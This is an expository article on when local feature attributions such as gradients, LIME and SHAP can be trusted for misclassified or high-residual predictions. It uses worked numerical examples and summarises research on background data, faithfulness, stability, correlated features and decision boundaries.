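# When local feature attributions can be trusted: explanations of misclassified and high-residual instances

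## What does a local feature attribution say about one prediction?

A local feature attribution gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for how much it contributed to one particular prediction. In an example from Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, a model predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment, which is €10,000 below its average prediction of €310,000 for all apartments. In one possible attribution of this difference, a nearby park added €30,000 to the prediction, the floor area added €10,000, the second-floor location contributed nothing, and a ban on cats subtracted €50,000.

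People consult such lists to debug a model or to decide whether to act on a prediction, and a bad prediction is an obvious reason to do so. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2019) studies sales forecasts at the Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize and concentrates on large errors because people are more curious about outcomes they did not expect than about outcomes that confirm their beliefs. How much the scores can help explain a bad prediction depends on what they measure, which depends on how the analyst computes them.

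### Wrong predictions and extreme errors

A model here is a function that takes the feature values $x$ of an instance (one row of data, or one image) and returns a number $f(x)$. In regression, that number is the prediction, such as a price or a month's sales. A classifier returns a score or probability for each class and usually predicts the class with the highest value. A misclassified instance is one whose predicted class differs from its observed class.

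Regression errors come in sizes. Biecek and Burzykowski, in the textbook chapter *Model Development*, define the residual of instance $i$ as the observed value minus the predicted value:

$$r_i = y_i - f(x_i).$$

A negative residual therefore means that the model predicted too much. Almost every regression prediction misses by something, so an analyst who wants to single out the bad ones needs a cutoff. Lucic and colleagues borrow theirs from outlier detection. Take all the model's errors on the test set. A quarter of them lie below the first quartile, $Q_1$, and three quarters lie below the third quartile, $Q_3$. Lucic and colleagues count an error $\epsilon$ as large if it exceeds the third quartile by more than one and a half times the gap between the two:

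$$\epsilon - Q_3 > 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1).$$

The algorithm applies the threshold to the absolute error, so predictions that are far too high and far too low both count. Suppose the lower and upper quartiles of a model's absolute errors are 1 and 2. The threshold is then 2 + 1.5 × (2 − 1) = 3.5, and an error of 5 is extreme. For a less accurate model with quartiles of 2 and 5, the threshold is 9.5, and the same error is not extreme. A high-residual instance is therefore extreme only relative to the same model's other errors, and the factor of 1.5 is a convention.

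### Gradient, LIME and SHAP

The cheapest way to score the features is to take the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature at the instance:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

A score of 3 means that if feature $i$ increases very slightly and the others stay fixed, the output rises by about three times as much. One backward pass through a neural network computes all the scores. The method needs a model with a usable slope, so it doesn't work for decision trees, whose output changes in steps and is flat in between.

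Gradients can also mislead where a curve is flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output climbs from 0 to about 0.993. At $x = 1$ the curve has levelled off and the slope is only about 0.034, so the gradient marks the one feature that produced the whole output as nearly irrelevant. A slope measures sensitivity, but most readers of an attribution want a contribution. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference with a linear model. The weight $w_i$ is the sensitivity, and it is the same for every instance. The contribution is $w_i(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$, the weight times the feature's difference from a reference value $\tilde{x}_i$, and it varies between instances.

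LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, works without access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier or regressor. The procedure makes many perturbed copies of the instance, runs the model on each copy, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. It then fits a simple linear model, the surrogate, to the model's outputs on those weighted copies. The surrogate's coefficients are the scores. Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

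$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

Here $z$ is a perturbed copy, and $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros that shows which parts of the original the copy keeps. $D$ is a distance, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that limits the number of features in the surrogate. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weights fall with distance, and so how large a neighbourhood the explanation describes. Software for tabular data commonly draws new feature values instead of switching features on and off. With more than two classes, Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately, so anyone explaining a misclassified instance has to choose whether to explain the predicted class or the true class.

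The third method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They adapted the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Start with no feature known, so that the best available prediction is the average one. Reveal the instance's features one at a time and record how much the prediction moves at each step. Because the size of a step usually depends on which features came before it, SHAP repeats this for every possible order and averages. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ for the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, the score of feature $i$ is

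$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the change from adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

In any single order each step begins where the previous one ended, so the steps together cover the whole distance from the average prediction to the actual one. Averaging over orders preserves this, and so

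$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy". The name can mislead here, because the property concerns whether the scores add up to the model's prediction, not whether that prediction is correct. They prove that, among methods that express a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values combine this property with two others: an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on that feature more. LIME with its usual weights has no such guarantee. Lucic and colleagues, who worked with sales figures typically in the millions, warn that the gap between LIME's surrogate and the model can be large enough to obscure which errors are large.

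Exact SHAP values require a prediction for every subset of features, or more than a million subsets for 20 features. A shortcut called TreeSHAP computes exact values in reasonable time for ensembles of decision trees. For most other models, the software samples some of the subsets or feature orders, so two runs can return slightly different scores.

### What stands in for an absent feature

The SHAP formula leaves open what $v(S)$ means in practice, because most models cannot accept a blank. The usual solution is to fill the gaps from a set of reference inputs, the background data, and to average the resulting predictions:

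$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})\big],$$

where $x_S$ holds the instance's own values for the features in $S$ and $x'_{\bar{S}}$ holds values from a background row for the rest. The documentation of the SHAP software package gives a bare case: if the background is all zeros, treating a feature as missing amounts to setting it to zero. Sarpong and Commey set out an alternative, which averages only over cases that agree with the known values. The two definitions coincide when the features are independent of one another and otherwise generally give different scores.

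Molnar uses a model that predicts the sex of penguins to show how much the background can matter. For one male penguin, the model gives a 0.21 probability of being female, compared with an average of 0.51. With penguins of all species as background, most features lower this probability, while bill length raises it the most. With only the bird's own species, the Adelie, as background, body weight becomes the reason for the low probability. The bird, the model and the prediction of 0.21 are the same in both calculations, and only the background differs. The "average prediction" in the sum above is also the average over whichever background the analyst chose.

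### A worked example

Suppose a regression model with two features predicts 14 for one instance. The prediction is 10 with neither feature known, 16 with only feature 1 known, and 8 with only feature 2 known. The features can become known in two orders, feature 1 first or feature 2 first.

| Order | Step for feature 1 | Step for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 16 − 10 = +6 | 14 − 16 = −2 |
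| 2, then 1 | 14 − 8 = +6 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +6 | −2 |

The scores sum to +4, which is the prediction of 14 minus the average prediction of 10. They are in the same unit as the prediction, as Letzgus and colleagues recommend for regression. If the model predicts in thousands of euros, feature 1 added 6,000 euros to the prediction. The observed value is 9, so the residual is 9 − 14 = −5, meaning the model predicted 5 too much. Given the quartiles of 1 and 2 assumed earlier, this is a high-residual instance.

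The two orders agree here because the features do not interact. If the prediction with both features known had been 18, feature 1 would have added 6 when it came first and 10 when it came second, for a score of +8. Feature 2 would have subtracted 2 when it came first and added 2 when it came second, so its score would have been zero even though revealing it changed the prediction in both orders.

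A linear model could produce the original four numbers. Suppose feature 1 has a weight of 3 and lies 2 units above its background average, while feature 2 has a weight of 1 and lies 2 units below its own. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the weight times the distance from the average, which gives 3 × 2 = +6 and 1 × (−2) = −2. The gradient is 3 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The two methods give feature 2 opposite signs because its below-average value lowers the prediction by 2, while raising that value would raise the prediction. Molnar warns that a positive Shapley value does not mean that a higher feature value would give a higher prediction. LIME could return either pair of numbers. Its surrogate, if fitted without a penalty, has coefficients of 6 and −2 when the inputs record whether each feature was kept or replaced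 by its background average in each copy of the instance, and 3 and 1 when the inputs are the raw feature values.

### Three questions about a wrong prediction

Attribution scores of +6 and −2 describe how the model got from its average output of 10 to its prediction of 14 with these feature values, given this background data. If that prediction missed by 5, a reader may also want to know what is true of the world or why the model was wrong, but the scores don't show either.

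An attribution does not by itself show that feature 1 drives the real outcome. Sarpong and Commey list claims from published applied papers, such as that a feature caused a prediction or that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They hold that no standard attribution method supports such claims without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose. A model built for prediction may also represent the phenomenon poorly. Biecek and Burzykowski contrast explanatory modelling, where analysts test theories about a phenomenon and want as little bias as possible, with predictive modelling, where they may accept some bias to reduce the overall error. An attribution can describe a predictive model correctly and still reflect that bias.

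Biecek and Burzykowski divide the expected squared error at a given point into three parts: variation in the outcome among instances with identical features, bias from a model of the wrong form, and variation in the prediction from one training sample to another. Any of these could explain the error of −5. The attributions of +6 and −2 don't help to tell them apart, because the SHAP calculation doesn't use the observed value of 9. In preliminary experiments by Lucic and colleagues on monthly store sales with 45 features, the features that LIME ranked highest were similar whether or not the prediction had a large error, so they gave no particular insight into why large errors occurred. This was one dataset and one method, but the arithmetic gives little reason to expect better elsewhere. Attributing the error itself requires a different calculation that includes the observed value.

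### Faithfulness, stability and local fit

Even for the question that the scores answer, "reliable" can mean several things. One is faithfulness, which is how well an attribution describes what the model does, whether or not the model is right. One common test perturbs the input and compares the change in output that the scores imply with the actual change. In the worked example, the scores imply that hiding feature 1 lowers the prediction by 6, and the model's output does fall from 14 to 8. The attribution is faithful on this test, even though the prediction of 14 is off by 5.

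Stability is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly or the analyst reruns the method. It is no substitute for faithfulness, because a method that returned the same list for every instance would be perfectly stable and worthless. A faithful attribution also has to change when the model's behaviour changes abruptly between two neighbouring inputs.

Local fit is how accurate the model is on instances near the one of interest. An analyst can measure it by comparing predictions with observed outcomes, without computing any attributions.

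The literature uses "local fidelity" for two of these properties. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to mean that an explanation matches the model's behaviour near the instance, which is a form of faithfulness. Biecek and Burzykowski, in the chapter *Local-diagnostics Plots*, use "local-fidelity plots" to compare the residuals of an instance's neighbours with those of the remaining data, which is local fit. If a model overpredicts by 5 throughout a neighbourhood, a LIME surrogate can still reproduce its outputs there exactly, so local fidelity is perfect in Ribeiro's sense and poor in the other. Only local fit is calculated from observed outcomes, so readers can tell which sense an author intends by checking whether the calculation uses them.

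## Does a wrong prediction make its explanation wrong?

In the worked example, the model predicted 14 and the observed value was 9. Suppose the 9 turns out to be a typing error for 14. The residual changes from −5 to zero, but the SHAP scores are still +6 and −2, because they are calculated from four predictions (10, 16, 8 and 14) and correcting the record changes none of them.

LIME and the gradient ignore the observed value too. LIME's perturbed copies of the instance have no observed outcomes, and the gradient depends only on the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) treats the two methods as similar because both approximate the model by a linear function in a region around the instance. The R function treeshap, which computes TreeSHAP, also has no input for the outcome. According to R Documentation's *Calculate SHAP values of a tree ensemble model*, it takes a model, the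 observations to explain and two on-off settings.

If the model and the background data are fixed, two apartments with identical features get identical attributions, apart from sampling noise, even if one sold for the predicted price and the other for half of it. If the attribution is faithful for one, it is faithful for the other, so a prediction error cannot by itself make an attribution unfaithful.

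This holds only while the model stays the same. A model is fitted to observed outcomes, so if the mistyped 9 was in the training data, correcting it and refitting the model could change the prediction and the scores for this instance and others.

A developer often wants a faithful account of a wrong prediction. In *Exploring Local Explanations of Nonlinear Models Using Animated Linear Projections*, Spyrison, Cook and Biecek (2022) argue that attributions explain the model's prediction and so can be a starting point for learning how the model got an instance wrong. They built an R package, cheem, for comparing badly predicted instances with well-predicted ones. *LandscapeSHAP* (2026) gives an example in which a linear classifier predicts a parameter $r$ of a dynamical system from the shape of its data. For $r$ = 4.1 and 4.3, one or two large loops in the data dominate the Shapley values. For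 a case that the classifier wrongly assigned to $r$ = 3.5, the highest values are noticeably weaker. The paper suggests that a linear model may not suit these data, or that a setting used to prepare them was a poor choice. The attribution could hint at these causes only because it described the faulty model correctly.

### Why errors and poor attributions can occur together

Some of the conditions that cause errors also make a model hard to explain, while others leave the attribution untouched.

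A wrong label on the instance being explained is harmless, as the typing error showed, but one in the training data can do harm because a flexible model may distort its predictions to reproduce it. The attribution for the mislabelled row then describes the distorted predictions faithfully, but a close neighbour may get quite different scores. The mislabelled row may show no error at all, since the model has learned to reproduce the wrong label.

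Noise in the outcome has much the same effect. If apartments with identical features sell for anything between €250,000 and €350,000, even the best model will miss some of the prices by a wide margin. Its attributions for these apartments can still be stable if it predicts a smooth average. They may not be if the model has fitted the noise in its training sample, because a different sample would have produced different bumps in its predictions.

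A missing feature leaves the attribution faithful but unhelpful. Suppose the outcome in the worked example was 9 because damp walls, which the dataset does not record, lowered the price by 5. The scores of +6 and −2 fully account for the prediction of 14 but do not reflect the damp. If the data include the age of the building, and old buildings are more often damp, the model may use age as a stand-in. The attribution will then correctly show that the model relied on age, but a reader may wrongly conclude that buyers dislike old buildings.

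When a model misses an interaction between features, its attribution can be easier to read than that of a more accurate model. Suppose that the two features in the worked example together lower the real outcome by 5, on top of their separate effects, and that the model only adds up the separate effects. Its prediction is wrong by 5, but the scores of +6 and −2 are the same whichever feature becomes known first. Now suppose a better model learns the interaction and correctly predicts 9, with the other three predictions unchanged. Feature 1 adds 6 if it comes first and only 1 if it comes second. Feature 2 subtracts 2 if it comes first and 7 if it comes second. The SHAP scores are +3.5 and −4.5, which match none of these steps. *FINCH* (2025) notes that SHAP includes interactions in its calculation but does not show them to the user. *Can I trust you more?* (2018) describes a further problem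 with linear LIME surrogates, which often fail to match the model's output where the model is nonlinear. The paper adds interaction terms to get a closer fit.

Sparse data are a more serious threat. Spyrison and colleagues warn that nonlinear models can vary wildly where the training set has few samples, and can make dramatically wrong predictions there. If the output changes a lot over short distances, attributions are unstable because neighbouring instances get different scores. A linear surrogate that averages over such a region may also have poor faithfulness, because it may not describe any part of the region well. Retraining on another sample could change the model's shape there, and therefore the attribution.

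An instance can be unusual even when each of its values is common. A floor area of 30 square metres is common and so are five bedrooms, but hardly any apartment has both. The model has few similar cases to learn from, so errors are likely. SHAP and LIME have a related problem because they run the model on altered versions of the instance. Many of these may be off-support inputs, meaning combinations of values that hardly occur in the data. The scores then depend partly on outputs that nobody has had reason to check. This can also happen with ordinary, well-predicted instances.

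Instances near a decision boundary are likely to be misclassified, but the effect on their attributions depends on how steeply the model's score changes. If the probability of a class rises smoothly from 0.49 to 0.51 between two neighbours, the predicted class changes while the SHAP values for that probability may barely move. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, the SHAP values have to change too. For LIME, the shape of the boundary also matters. *An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity* (2020) warns that treating a curved boundary as locally straight can produce serious errors, and replaces the linear surrogate with one that can follow a curve.

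A model can misclassify two loan applicants and still have much more reliable SHAP scores for one than for the other. Suppose the first applicant has hundreds of close neighbours in the training data, and the model gives all of them, including the applicant, a repayment probability of about 0.95. The applicant repaid, but a clerk recorded a default. These SHAP scores are about as reliable as SHAP scores get, because slightly changing the applicant's data or retraining the model would barely change them. Ranking features by gradient would mean little here, since the model's output is nearly flat in this region. The second applicant also repaid, but has no close neighbours and a predicted probability of 0.48, just on the default side of a boundary whose position depends on a few distant rows. A slightly higher income or a different training sample could rearrange this applicant's scores. The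 scores would be just as unstable if the applicant had defaulted and the prediction had been correct.

### Which class do the scores explain?

Some attributions look wrong only because they explain a different output from the one the reader expects. A misclassified instance has one list of scores for the predicted class and another for the true class. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so each SHAP score for one class is the negative of the score for the other. A reader who confuses the two lists will get every sign backwards, and the features that raised the probability of the wrong class will appear to have lowered it.

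With three or more classes, the lists are no longer mirror images. In the following invented example, the true class is A and the model predicts B.

| Class | Average probability | Probability for this instance | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.36 | 0.40 | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| B (predicted) | 0.20 | 0.55 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.05 | −0.44 | +0.05 |

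Feature 1 has the highest score for the predicted class, B, but it raised the probability of the true class, A, almost as much, mostly at the expense of class C. To find out why the model ranked B above A, an analyst can subtract the scores for A from the scores for B. This works for SHAP because its scores are weighted sums of model outputs, so the score for a difference between two outputs equals the difference between their scores. The result is +0.06 for feature 1 and +0.25 for feature 2, so feature 2 accounts for most of the confusion between A and B. All three lists are correct, but each describes a different aspect of the error.

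An analyst can also end up explaining neither the predicted class nor the true one. *Getting started with cheem* (Spyrison, 2022) converts three penguin species to whole numbers before fitting a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The forest therefore predicts a number, and the SHAP scores show what pushed that number up or down. The package's later source code, in *R/1_cheem_lists.r*, rounds numeric predictions to get classes. R normally numbers categories alphabetically, which would make Adelie 1, Chinstrap 2 and Gentoo 3. If half the trees predicted 1 for a bird and half predicted 3, the average would be 2 and the bird would be classified as a Chinstrap, although no tree had predicted that species. The tutorial's example is a Gentoo misclassified as a Chinstrap. With this numbering, a positive SHAP score for that bird means a push towards a higher number, which is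 towards Gentoo once the prediction is above 2.

### Two predictions from one random forest

A random forest can produce two predictions for each row of its training data. Each tree normally trains on a random sample of rows, drawn with replacement, that leaves out a little over a third of them. The out-of-bag prediction for a row averages only the trees that did not train on it, so it resembles a prediction for a new case. The full forest's prediction averages all the trees, nearly two thirds of which were trained on the row's observed outcome.

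Out-of-bag and full-forest predictions can differ greatly on training rows. Wolski (2019), in *randomForest out of bag prediction*, asked an R mailing list about a forest of 50 trees that misclassified 839 of its 5,000 training rows out of bag but none with the full forest. If an analyst computed SHAP scores for the full forest on one of those 839 rows, the scores would explain a correct prediction and would seem to leave the out-of-bag error unexplained.

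A later version of the cheem tutorial contains this mismatch. In *Getting started with cheem*, Spyrison (2025) fits a random forest to the alcohol content of wines and requests its predictions without supplying any data, which returns the out-of-bag predictions (R Documentation, *predict method for random forest objects*). The tutorial then computes SHAP scores with treeshap. The code that prepares a forest for treeshap, *R/unify_randomForest.R*, collects every tree and divides the trees' predictions by the number of trees. The scores therefore explain the full forest's predictions, while any residual calculated from the tutorial's predictions is an out-of-bag residual. The package avoids the mismatch in its stored example of house prices in Ames, Iowa. The code in R Documentation's *Ames random forest model predictions and shap values* supplies the data, so the full forest produces both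 the predictions and the scores.

Suppose, as in the worked example, that the out-of-bag prediction is 14, the observed value is 9 and the average prediction is 10. The trees trained on this row, including its observed value, predict 9.5 on average. They make up about 63% of the forest, so the full forest predicts roughly 0.63 × 9.5 + 0.37 × 14 ≈ 11.2. The SHAP scores therefore add up to +1.2, but the out-of-bag prediction, which the analyst wants to explain, is 4 above the average. The analyst can detect this mismatch by adding the scores to the average prediction and comparing the total with the out-of-bag prediction.

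Using the full forest for both steps removes the mismatch, but it also hides most of the errors if the instances come from the training data. The release notes in CRAN's *cheem v0.4.2* suggest a similar difficulty with the package's saved classification models, which needed replacing because "they fit too well to work as illustrations". Explaining instances that the forest never trained on is cleaner, because every tree is then out of bag and the two predictions are the same.

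### Explanations without support in the data

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) raise an objection that applies to right and wrong predictions alike. A classifier returns an output for every input, even in regions where it had no training data, and its behaviour there may be an artefact of the learning algorithm. A method that explains a finished model by running it on generated inputs, without access to the training data, cannot distinguish such artefacts from patterns the model learned. The explanation may therefore be faithful to the model but have no basis in any real case. Their example is a physician who receives a diagnosis with an explanation based on no existing medical cases.

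They tested this with counterfactual explanations, which show a nearby input that the model assigns to a different class. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly predicted training row of the same class without crossing a decision boundary. For each test instance, they sampled points out to the nearest correctly predicted training row of the other class and checked which of the sampled counterfactuals were justified. Across five combinations of dataset and model, 29% to 81% of instances had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby.

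The problem varied more across datasets than that range suggests. On the iris flower dataset, 41% of instances had an unjustified counterfactual nearby, but on average only 0.05% of the counterfactuals around an instance were unjustified. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, the two figures were 81% and 26.6%. Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing counterfactual methods on the instances at highest risk, where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the resulting explanations were justified, depending on the method and dataset.

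The experiment did not include feature attributions, so its percentages do not apply to them. A counterfactual is a single point, which can land in a small isolated region of the wrong class. SHAP and LIME combine many model outputs, so a small region would barely affect their scores, though a large unsupported one could. The results also do not tie the problem to misclassification. Laugel and colleagues expect a greater risk for instances far from the decision boundary, because the search for a counterfactual covers a wider area. A model often classifies these instances with the most confidence.

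In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether a model correctly characterises the data from whether an explanation correctly describes the model. Of the 150 business research papers they reviewed that used SHAP or LIME, 42% drew conclusions about the data from the explanations. They then simulated data with known linear effects and found that the attribution scores typically did not match those effects, even in sign. This happened even when the model predicted well and the features were independent, so a correct prediction does not guarantee that the scores reflect the true effects in the data.

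Part of the disagreement arises because a SHAP score measures a contribution, not the effect of a change. Ragodos and colleagues propose, as one partial remedy, dividing each SHAP score by the feature's distance from its mean. In the linear version of the worked example, this gives 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and −2 ÷ −2 = 1, which are the model's weights. Even with such corrections, they recommend using attributions only to suggest hypotheses about the data, which researchers must then test separately.

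Laugel and colleagues concluded that no satisfactory method yet produced explanations faithful to both the classifier and the real data, and advised using the training instances in the meantime. Some explanation methods now fit their local model only to existing rows, which keeps artificial inputs out of the calculation. In a sparse region, however, the nearest real rows may be far away, in which case the explanation describes a much larger neighbourhood. Using only existing rows may also hide a model's absurd behaviour in empty regions. The next customer whose data fall in such a region will get an absurd prediction, and an explanation that exposes the problem gives the developer a chance to fix it first.

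## How do sparse data, correlated features and nearby boundaries distort an attribution?

SHAP runs the model mostly on hybrids, which take some feature values from the instance and the rest from a background row. When features are correlated, many of these hybrids are off-support. A two-feature model is enough to show how much off-support hybrids can change the scores.

The model takes two features, each either 0 or 1. The background data contain the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) in equal parts, so the features always agree. The model outputs 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), and both predictions are correct. It also outputs $a$ at (1, 0) and $b$ at (0, 1), the two combinations that never occur in the data.

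To explain the prediction at (1, 1), SHAP needs four averages. With neither feature known, the average prediction is 0.5. With only feature 1 known, SHAP keeps its value of 1 and takes feature 2 from the background. Half the time this produces (1, 0) and half the time (1, 1), so the average is $(a+1)/2$. With only feature 2 known it is $(b+1)/2$, and with both known it is 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

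$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\Big[\tfrac{a+1}{2}-\tfrac12\Big]+\tfrac12\Big[1-\tfrac{b+1}{2}\Big]=\frac{1+a-b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2=\frac{1+b-a}{4}.$$

The scores always add up to 0.5, but how the features share it depends entirely on the two outputs that never matter in practice.

| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same output at both unseen combinations | any value | equal to $a$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
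| Copies feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Copies feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Erratic off the data | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 |

All four models make identical predictions on every row that can occur, so no accuracy check on real data can distinguish them. For the erratic model, feature 2 appears to lower the prediction by one unit. This score is faithful in a narrow sense, because the model does output 5 at (1, 0), but it is useless for understanding how the model treats real cases.

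One way to avoid this is to average only over background rows that agree with the known values. Either feature then determines the other, and both score 0.25 whatever $a$ and $b$ are. But a model that copies feature 1 and ignores feature 2 also gets 0.25 for both features. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) calls this conditional version controversial because it can give credit to unrelated features.

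This problem is not necessarily worse for a badly predicted instance. Suppose the combination (1, 0) does appear, the erratic model predicts 5, and the observed value is 1. The same calculation gives scores of $a/2$ and $(a-1)/2$, or 2.5 and 2. These scores don't depend on $b$, and the only unsupported output they use is the prediction of 5 that the analyst wants to explain. The scores for the perfect prediction at (1, 1) depend on two unsupported outputs, neither of which is the prediction being explained. With more features, both instances would produce many unsupported hybrids. LIME has the same problem when it draws a new value for each feature separately.

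### Correlated features and retrained models

The model that copies feature 1 and the model that copies feature 2 are equally accurate, so chance may determine which of them a training run produces. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of features, training can produce one model that favours the first and another that favours the second. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training could produce, and complete if it ranks every pair without ties.

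The proof is short. A complete ranking must rank one of the two features first. A stable ranking keeps that feature first for every model, including the model that relies more on the other feature, and for that model the ranking is unfaithful. Caraker and colleagues also show that the condition holds for ordinary training procedures with some randomness, if the correlated features have symmetrical roles in the data.

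Their theorem concerns global importance, such as the average absolute SHAP score over many instances, but the same proof works for one instance. At (1, 1), one copying model gives the two features scores of 0.5 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 0.5, so no fixed ranking can be faithful to both models. Caraker and colleagues also argue that rankings for single instances are on average at least as unstable as global ones. They assume that averaging over instances reduces the noise without changing the gap between two features, which need not be true.

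Their experiments suggest the problem is common. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, they trained 50 gradient-boosted models (sequences of small decision trees) on the same data with different random seeds, and 102 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable. The severity is harder to predict. For gradient boosting, their basic formula implies that a model will use the dominant feature of a pair $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as often as the other, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 this is about 5.3, but the measured ratios ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

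As a remedy, they average absolute SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models and report interchangeable features as tied. This is useful for learning what models of this kind tend to learn. It is less helpful for investigating one wrong prediction, because the deployed model may have relied on feature 1 alone, and a tie would hide that.

At (1, 1), replacing one copying model with the other changes the scores but not the prediction, so an analyst who retrains the model and gets the same prediction cannot conclude that the scores are also unchanged. At (1, 0), which breaks the correlation, one model predicts 1 and the other predicts 0, so at least one is wrong. The scores also change, from 0.5 and 0 to 0 and −0.5.

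### LIME's width at a boundary

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues use a two-feature function to show what happens near a sudden change in a model's output:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}2x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1>0\\ -x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1\le 0.\end{cases}$$

When feature 2 equals 2, the output is 8 on the right of the boundary and −4 on the left. For an instance just to the left, at $x_1=-0.1$, slightly increasing feature 2 lowers the output with a slope of −4, whereas the slope on the right is +8.

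A LIME surrogate fitted to raw feature values has only one coefficient for feature 2, so it blends the two slopes. If a share $w$ of the total weight lies on the right, the coefficient is $8w-4(1-w)$, or $12w-4$, which is positive when $w$ exceeds one third. The table assumes that the weighted copies are normally distributed around the instance, with the same standard deviation for both features.

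| Standard deviation | Weight across the boundary | Coefficient of feature 1 | Coefficient of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | almost 0% | 0 | −4 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 29 | −2.1 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 10 | +1 |

At the narrowest width, the surrogate describes the left side correctly but does not show that a boundary is close. At a width of 0.1, feature 1 dominates because the surrogate fits a slope to a jump. At 0.5, feature 2 has the wrong sign for the instance's side of the boundary. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found this error when they fitted a local linear model to the function and feature 2 received a clearly positive score for $x_1$ between −0.4 and 0.

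The usual software for tabular data has the opposite problem. It weights each copy by how many of the instance's features the copy keeps, which does not guarantee that copies with closer values count for more. In the experiment, both tabular LIME and SHAP gave feature 1 a constant score on each side of the boundary, regardless of the instance's distance from it. With standard normal background data and independent features, the SHAP score of feature 1 is +3.75 everywhere to the right of the boundary and −3.75 everywhere to the left. An instance at $x_1=3$, too far from the boundary for a small change to move it across, gets the same score as one at $x_1=0.01$.

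SHAP's calculation is correct here. Half of the background rows lie on the left, and being on the right raises the output compared with them. But the attribution will still mislead a reader who takes "local" to mean "about small changes to this instance."

### Local reference data and what they cost

The remedy that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose, Neighbourhood SHAP, keeps the SHAP formula but gives more weight to background rows that resemble the instance. The prediction with only the features in $S$ known becomes a weighted average over the background rows $x'_i$:

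$$v(S)=\frac{\sum_i d_i\, f(x_S,x'_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_i d_i}, \qquad d_i=\exp\!\big(-D(x_{\bar S},x'_{i,\bar S})^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

The distance $D$ between the instance and the background row uses only the absent features. A very large width $\sigma$ gives ordinary SHAP. A small width compares an instance far to the right of the boundary only with others on the right, and the score of feature 1 shrinks towards zero.

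The choice can reverse an attribution's sign. In a model of daily bicycle rentals, temperature on one unusually hot day had a positive SHAP score but a negative score under Neighbourhood SHAP with a narrow neighbourhood. Rentals rise with temperature in the data as a whole (a correlation of 0.47), but the correlation was −0.08 among days about as hot as this one. This local correlation only weakly supports a negative score, but it does suggest that more warmth no longer increased rentals.

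Local reference data also reduce the use of off-support inputs. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish real rows from the hybrids, and the classifiers did significantly worse when the replacement values came from nearby rows. They add that the data must be reasonably connected, which the data in the first example, (0, 0) and (1, 1), are not. If a background row's weight is divided by ten for each feature on which it differs from the instance, the erratic model's scores at (1, 1) become +0.23 and −0.22, which add up to 0.01. The unseen output of 5 now accounts for nearly all of the explanation, because (1, 0) is closer to the instance than the real row (0, 0) is.

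The analyst also has to choose a distance and a width, and Euclidean distance can be misleading when there are many features. Trying several widths takes little extra computation, since the model outputs can be reused and only the weights change. But the scores now add up to the difference between the prediction and the neighbourhood's average prediction, which makes them hard to compare with ordinary SHAP scores.

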